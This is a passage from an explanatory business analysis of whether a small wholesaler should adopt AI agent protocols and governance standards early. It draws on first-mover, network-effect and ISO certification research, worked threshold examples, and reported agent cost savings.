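A firm that adopts early may also get access to partners. If Alder gives connected customers instant quotes and the newest stock figures, the wholesaler can promise ovens to a restaurant while a rival is still waiting for a reply to an email. An early adopter may also have some influence on the standard, since a committee can change a field more easily before thousands of firms have built software around it. It can also earn trust, because a hotel chain that worries about its suppliers' agents may prefer a supplier that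 can produce a register, test results and a stop procedure.

These gains may not last. In the encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage*, Marvin Lieberman, who teaches strategy at UCLA, argues that a pioneer can defend its lead only if its market has at least one of four features. The wholesaler has little claim to any of them:

| Feature | How it protects a pioneer | The wholesaler's position |
|---|---|---|
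| Technology it can keep to itself | Patents, secrecy or faster learning hold rivals back | Anyone can use A2A, so only the learning is its own |
| Scarce resources it can take first | Rivals find the best sites or materials gone | Alder can connect to any number of customers |
| Switching costs | Customers find it expensive to leave | An open protocol makes it easier for a customer to leave |
| Network effects | The product gets better as more people use it | Every firm on A2A shares this benefit |

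Lieberman writes about firms that sell something new, but the wholesaler is only adopting a standard that other companies wrote. The software company that sells PUR-01 fits his description better. If its customers store years of approvals in its format, they face switching costs that help the company keep them, an advantage the wholesaler lacks.

UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* calls Lieberman arguably the field's loudest sceptic, although he has never published an empirical study of the question. His entry summarises other people's research, which he thinks has serious flaws. Many studies measure market share or survival because profit is harder to measure. Records may also start with the first firm that succeeded, which leaves out pioneers that failed and makes going first look safer than it was.

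### What followers save

Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, list four disadvantages of going first, which are advantages for later entrants. Later entrants can use what the pioneer paid for, and they can wait until uncertainty about technology and customers is resolved. A change in technology can give them a new opportunity to enter the market. The pioneer may also be slow to adapt because it has built its operations around the old way of working.

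All four disadvantages could affect a firm that connects its agents early. If the wholesaler and Alder spend three months working out how to label a message as an enquiry or an order, and the label then becomes part of a published extension, their rivals can use it without doing that work. A firm that had built its connections on version 0.3 of A2A had to rework them for version 1.0, which later adopters could avoid by starting with the new format. IBM's protocol merged into A2A less than five months after Google published A2A, so anyone who had adopted IBM's protocol faced a migration. The fourth disadvantage, which is harder to see from outside, is that a purchasing team that has spent a year building workarounds may keep them after the standard no longer requires them.

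Security can also improve while a firm waits. MCP's July 2026 version tightened authorisation, so firms that connected before then ran for a time with weaker checks. But a firm that waits benefits only if others find and publish the flaws, and it must still configure its own systems properly. The customers who lost data through Drift were using OAuth, which was already an established standard.

According to Lieberman's entry, the best moment for a follower is when an industry settles on a "dominant design", a form of the product that suits most customers at a fairly low cost. The message format for connections between agents may be close to that point. Approvals seem some way from it, since A2A doesn't specify what an approval covers or how long it lasts. The wholesaler could therefore adopt the message format now and delay buying an elaborate system for exchanging approvals.

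Followers can copy published software and contract terms cheaply, but they can't copy a purchasing manager who has learned which drafts to distrust.

### Expectations and waiting

A connection standard has a further problem, because its value depends on who else uses it. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, built the classic model of such products. In the model, a buyer will pay up to

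r + v(yᵉ)

Here r is what the product is worth to that buyer by itself, yᵉ is the number of users the buyer expects in its network, and v is the value of having those users. Each extra user increases v, but by less than the one before. Buyers must decide before they know how large the network will be, and the market is in equilibrium only when their expectations prove correct.

Expectations about how many firms will join a standard can be self-fulfilling. Suppose connecting through A2A costs the wholesaler $3,000 a year, and each connected supplier saves it $200 a year in phone calls and typing. It needs 15 connected suppliers to break even. If wholesalers generally expect only five suppliers to connect, they stay away, and suppliers then have little reason to connect. If they expect 40, they join and the suppliers follow, even though the technology is the same. This is why companies behind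 a protocol publicise their lists of supporters, and why a firm should ask how many of its own suppliers are on the list.

Katz and Shapiro also explain why companies disagree about open standards. Suppose one agent platform has 900 customers and another has 100, and their agents can't communicate with each other. If the two become compatible, every customer can reach 1,000 firms. The large platform's customers gain 100 contacts and the small platform's customers gain 900, so the large platform loses most of what made it attractive. In the model, firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society overall, while small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when its costs to society exceed its benefits. Google's decision to give A2A away is consistent with this, because Google had no dominant network of connected business agents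 to protect. The greater risk is that a company whose platform later becomes dominant may lose interest in keeping its agents open to others.

The model covers only a single period, so it can't be used to work out when a firm should join. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied that question in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) and showed that firms can stay with an old standard even though all of them would be better off with a new one. This happens when no firm knows how keen the others are. If the firms knew that they all preferred the new standard, they would all switch. Without that knowledge, a very keen firm will still switch first and hope that others follow. But if every firm is only mildly keen, none will go first, even though each would switch if others already had.

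This problem is smaller than it sounds for the wholesaler, because PUR-01 only has to connect with the suppliers the wholesaler buys from, whereas a telephone is of little use until many people have one. If Alder and two others supply most of its ovens and fridges, Ortiz can phone them, ask whether they would connect, and agree a date. Three willing suppliers could be more useful to the wholesaler than 150 supporting organisations that sell it nothing.

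### When is it worth joining early?

Whether to join early depends on the standard's chance of success, as an invented example shows. Suppose joining costs a firm 100 and earns it 80 in the first year if the standard succeeds, which happens with probability p. If the standard fails, the firm loses the 100. A firm that waits a year pays the 100 only if the standard has succeeded, but it misses the first year's 80. Earnings after the first year are the same in both cases, so they don't affect the decision.

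- Joining now is worth −100 + 80p.
- Waiting is worth −100p.

Joining now is better if −100 + 80p is greater than −100p. That requires 180p to exceed 100, so p, the chance of success, must be above about 0.56.

Now suppose that 60 of the 100 pays for internal governance, such as the agent register, permissions, tests and stop procedure. The wholesaler needs these for PUR-01 even if it never connects to another firm's agent, so only the other 40 depends on whether it joins now or waits. Joining now is worth −40 + 80p and waiting is worth −40p, so the threshold falls to 40/120, or one third.

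That is a large reduction, but it applies only if the wholesaler would run the agent anyway. A firm with no agents would be building all this governance just to join, so its threshold is still 0.56.

The example also leaves out most disadvantages of going first. The next table adds some of them to the second case, again with invented figures.

| Change to the example | Joining now | Waiting | Joining early pays if p is above |
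|---|---|---|---|
| None | −40 + 80p | −40p | 0.33 |
| Followers connect for half the price | −40 + 80p | −20p | 0.40 |
| A new version forces 20 of rework if the standard succeeds | −40 + 60p | −40p | 0.40 |
| A 5% chance of a security loss of 200 in the first year | −50 + 80p | −40p | 0.42 |
| All three | −50 + 60p | −20p | 0.63 |

Each change looks modest, but together they raise the threshold above its original level. The wholesaler can lower it again by connecting to one supplier for enquiries only, which costs less and leaves less to steal.

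Other omissions could matter more. The model treats p as fixed, but a large buyer that joins may persuade its suppliers to follow, which would raise p. It assumes a firm that waits will know after a year whether the standard has succeeded, which can't happen if everyone waits. It gives early firms no lasting benefit, such as influence on the standard or a customer who stays. It also compares joining now only with joining later, so a firm has to check separately whether joining is worth the money at all. Nobody can measure p for a protocol less than two years old, but the wholesaler can still use the threshold to judge how confident it needs to be in A2A before joining.

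### Evidence from older management standards

Agents are too new for long-term studies of firms that governed them early. The nearest evidence concerns ISO 9000, a family of quality management standards dating from the 1980s. Outside auditors certify firms against one of these standards, ISO 9001, as they do with ISO/IEC 42001.

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared certified companies in California with similar uncertified ones, nearly 1,000 in all. The certified companies were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among the survivors, the certified companies also had faster growth in sales, employment, total payroll and average pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

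Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch (2005) studied the financial results of publicly traded American manufacturers with ISO 9000 certificates from 1987 to 1997. They matched each one with uncertified firms in the same industry that had been similar in size or profitability before certification. Three years after certification, the certified firms significantly outperformed their matches. *Impact of ISO 9000 certification on firm performance*, a study of Brazilian companies, also associates certification with higher sales and lower costs relative to sales, though its small sample limits how far the result generalises.

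Certification might help firms by improving how they work or by making customers trust them more. Ann Terlaak and Andrew King tried to separate the two in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006). They followed American factories over time and found that certified factories grew faster after certification, but improvements in their operations did not explain the growth. The effect was larger where buyers had more trouble finding out about suppliers, which suggests customers were using the certificate as a signal.

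The record is mixed. Su, Dhanorkar and Linderman (2015), in *A competitive advantage from the implementation timing of ISO management standards*, cite three studies that found a benefit from ISO 9001, three that found no significant benefit, and one in which the benefits faded over time. A standard makes firms more alike, so a certificate distinguishes its holder less as more rivals get one. By 2011 auditors had issued more than 1.1 million ISO 9001 certificates.

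Su and colleagues studied whether early adopters of ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, gained an advantage. They compared early and late adopters in five industries and did not include non-adopters. Early adopters could gain an advantage, but it was temporary and depended on how competitive their industry was and how much experience they already had with ISO 9001. The two standards share requirements for audits, training and document control, so an experienced firm had less to learn.

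In *Implementing ISO 9000*, Naveh, Marcus and Moon (2004) surveyed 1,150 quality managers whose organisations had adopted the standard, and found that learning explained performance better than timing did. Early adopters did well if they learned from their own experience, and later adopters did well if they learned from other firms. The researchers had expected later adopters to do worse, because they often adopt under pressure from customers and merely imitate others. The managers were describing the results of their own work, so they may have overstated them, but the finding is plausible. A wholesaler that connects in 2026 and never reads its logs could easily end up behind one that connects in 2028 after studying other firms' incidents.

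### How far does this apply to agents?

These studies apply best to ISO/IEC 42001, which uses the same kind of audit, and to the internal records and reviews behind it. A firm that already holds an ISO 9001 certificate probably has a head start, as the ISO 14001 adopters did.

The signal may be weaker for agents, though. A factory that follows its quality procedures tends to make consistent parts, and its customers can inspect the parts when they arrive. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit doesn't normally test the agents, so a customer has less reason to treat the certificate as evidence that they are safe. Buyers may learn this after a few certified firms have embarrassing failures.

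The older studies apply poorly to A2A and MCP. A factory could benefit from ISO 9001 even if none of its suppliers had it, but a connection protocol is useless unless another party also uses it. Management standards also change slowly, so an early adopter of ISO 9001 could expect its investment to keep its value for years. Early adopters of an agent protocol have to budget for rebuilding, because these protocols can change quickly. A2A went from first publication to an incompatible version 1.0 in 11 months.

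### Do well-run firms simply govern more?

Well-managed firms are more likely to get a certificate and more likely to grow, so all the comparisons between certified and uncertified firms could make the certificate look effective even if it did nothing.

In a hypothetical group of 100 wholesalers, half are well run. The well-run firms grow by 6% a year and the others by 2%, with or without a certificate. Forty of the 50 well-run firms get certified, compared with ten of the others. The certified firms therefore grow by an average of 5.2% a year and the uncertified ones by 2.8%. A researcher who compared the two groups would find a gap of 2.4 percentage points, all of it due to management.

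Matching reduces this problem by comparing firms that had the same size, industry or past profit. It can't match firms on anything nobody recorded, such as whether the managing director reads incident reports. Causation can also run backwards. A company that expects to win a large contract may get certified because the customer requires it, then grow because of the contract. Comparing early with late adopters, as Su and colleagues did, removes the difference between firms that adopt and firms that never do, but good managers may also adopt sooner. In Lieberman's terms, a pioneer may succeed because of the skills that let it go first rather than because it was first.

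The same doubt applies to surveys about agents. EY's survey linked connected AI controls with reported savings. The controls may have produced the savings, but firms with tidy data and competent IT departments would find it easier both to connect their controls and to save money. More convincing evidence would come from a company that introduced the same controls at its branches in random order and compared costs and incidents. None of the studies of agents and governance described here used this design.

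### What have agents saved so far?

The firmest figures come from single cases. IMDA reports that Dayos took 45 days to switch its IT tickets to an agent and saves $121,000 a year on licences. That saving is before the cost of building and running the agent, which Dayos built itself, and of the engineers who still approve or handle four in ten tickets. Dayos doesn't disclose those costs. Another company would have to buy the platform, which starts at $60,000 a year. If it saved the same amount on licences, it would have at most $61,000 a year left before paying anyone to install the agent or check its work.

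At a large financial institution in Hong Kong, Cyber Sierra's agent for security questionnaires cut a task that typically took more than 100 hours of manual work to 15 minutes, according to IMDA. It isn't clear whether the 15 minutes includes a person's review. Such questionnaires usually contain hundreds of questions, and spending two minutes checking each of 300 answers would add ten hours, which would still leave a saving of about 90%. The saving also depends on how many questions, if any, are left for staff to answer, because the agent revises drafts that fail automated tests but stops after three failed attempts.

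Both cases come from companies that sell the product, but they show that agents can save money on repetitive, document-heavy work. Neither shows a benefit from adopting early, because a firm that bought the same product two years later might save as much and pay less.

Firms can also misjudge their own savings. In a 2025 experiment, METR, which tests AI, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools but believed afterwards that they had been about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since early 2025, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is a reason to distrust any survey that asks managers how much time their agents save. The wholesaler could avoid this problem by timing the manager's ordering for a month before PUR-01 starts.

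The most widely repeated figure on failed projects is a forecast rather than a count of actual cancellations. Gartner, a research firm, predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. A cancellation may be a good outcome, because a firm that stops a poor trial after six weeks loses much less than one that keeps it running.

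Most companies are still at an early stage with AI agents. Business Standard reports that only 16% of the 500 enterprises surveyed by Infosys and HfS Research had deployed agents across the whole company. The same share, though not necessarily the same firms, said their cyber security could readily handle threats specific to agents, and 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Infosys has a reason to find firms unprepared, because it sells the services they would need. But the figures fit the cautious practice that other surveys found, and they suggest that a firm starting now is still fairly early.

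If an organisation waits, its employees may start using agents without approval, a risk the threshold example leaves out. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports on an Amazon Web Services (AWS) study based on interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations, some of which still used approval processes designed for six-month IT projects. If a team has to wait a month for permission to run a two-week experiment, it may go ahead without asking. The firm can then end up with agents but no register, permissions or logs, which is worse than either adopting properly or waiting.

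In a survey commissioned by AWS, more than half of European businesses used AI, but only 24% had a documented approach to using it responsibly, and 10% had a strategy for governing their data. AWS sells AI services and benefits if firms approve projects faster, but its argument is still a good reason to write a short policy before employees start using AI, even if the firm doesn't plan to connect to anyone else for another two years.

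### Which firms should go first?

Lieberman's entry advises many established companies to be "fast followers". They have the staff, money and distribution to expand quickly once a market takes shape, so they lose little by letting others experiment. Start-ups can't win that way, so they may do better as pioneers. A large retailer could follow this advice by testing agents internally, watching how A2A develops, and connecting hundreds of suppliers at once when the approval format is stable.

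A very large buyer can also make the standard succeed. If a supermarket chain told its suppliers that it would take orders only through A2A, many would connect within the year. The wholesaler doesn't have that power. The argument for pioneering doesn't really apply to it either, because although it is small, it isn't a start-up with a new product to sell. Its advantage is that it can change course quickly. One IT manager and three suppliers can run a trial in a month, and if the trial fails, there is no company-wide programme to unwind.

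Regulation already requires a bank to document its systems, control access and report incidents, so more of its spending on agents goes on things it needs either way, which lowers its threshold for joining. But a leak of clients' records could cost it far more than a leak of oven prices would cost the wholesaler, which raises the threshold. Such a bank has good reason to set up internal controls early and delay outside connections. An unregulated firm has more freedom to experiment, but probably has more basic governance still to build.

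A certificate's value depends partly on whether a firm mostly buys or mostly sells. Terlaak and King's results suggest that a signal helps a supplier most when customers can't easily judge the supplier in other ways. A company whose agents process customers' payroll data is hard to inspect from outside, so an early certificate could win it business. Alder's customers can inspect its ovens themselves, so a certificate would probably help it less. A buyer gains less from displaying a certificate than from asking its suppliers for evidence, which takes little effort.

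The wholesaler buys from Alder and sells to restaurants and hotels, so it is in both positions. As a buyer, it can let Alder pay for the sales agent and connect once connecting gets cheaper. As a seller, it could hold off on ISO/IEC 42001 until a customer asks for it. If a hotel chain that brings in $40,000 of profit a year announced that it would soon require the certificate, the wholesaler could compare that profit with the auditor's quote. By then the certificate might no longer set the wholesaler apart from its rivals, but getting it would keep the customer.
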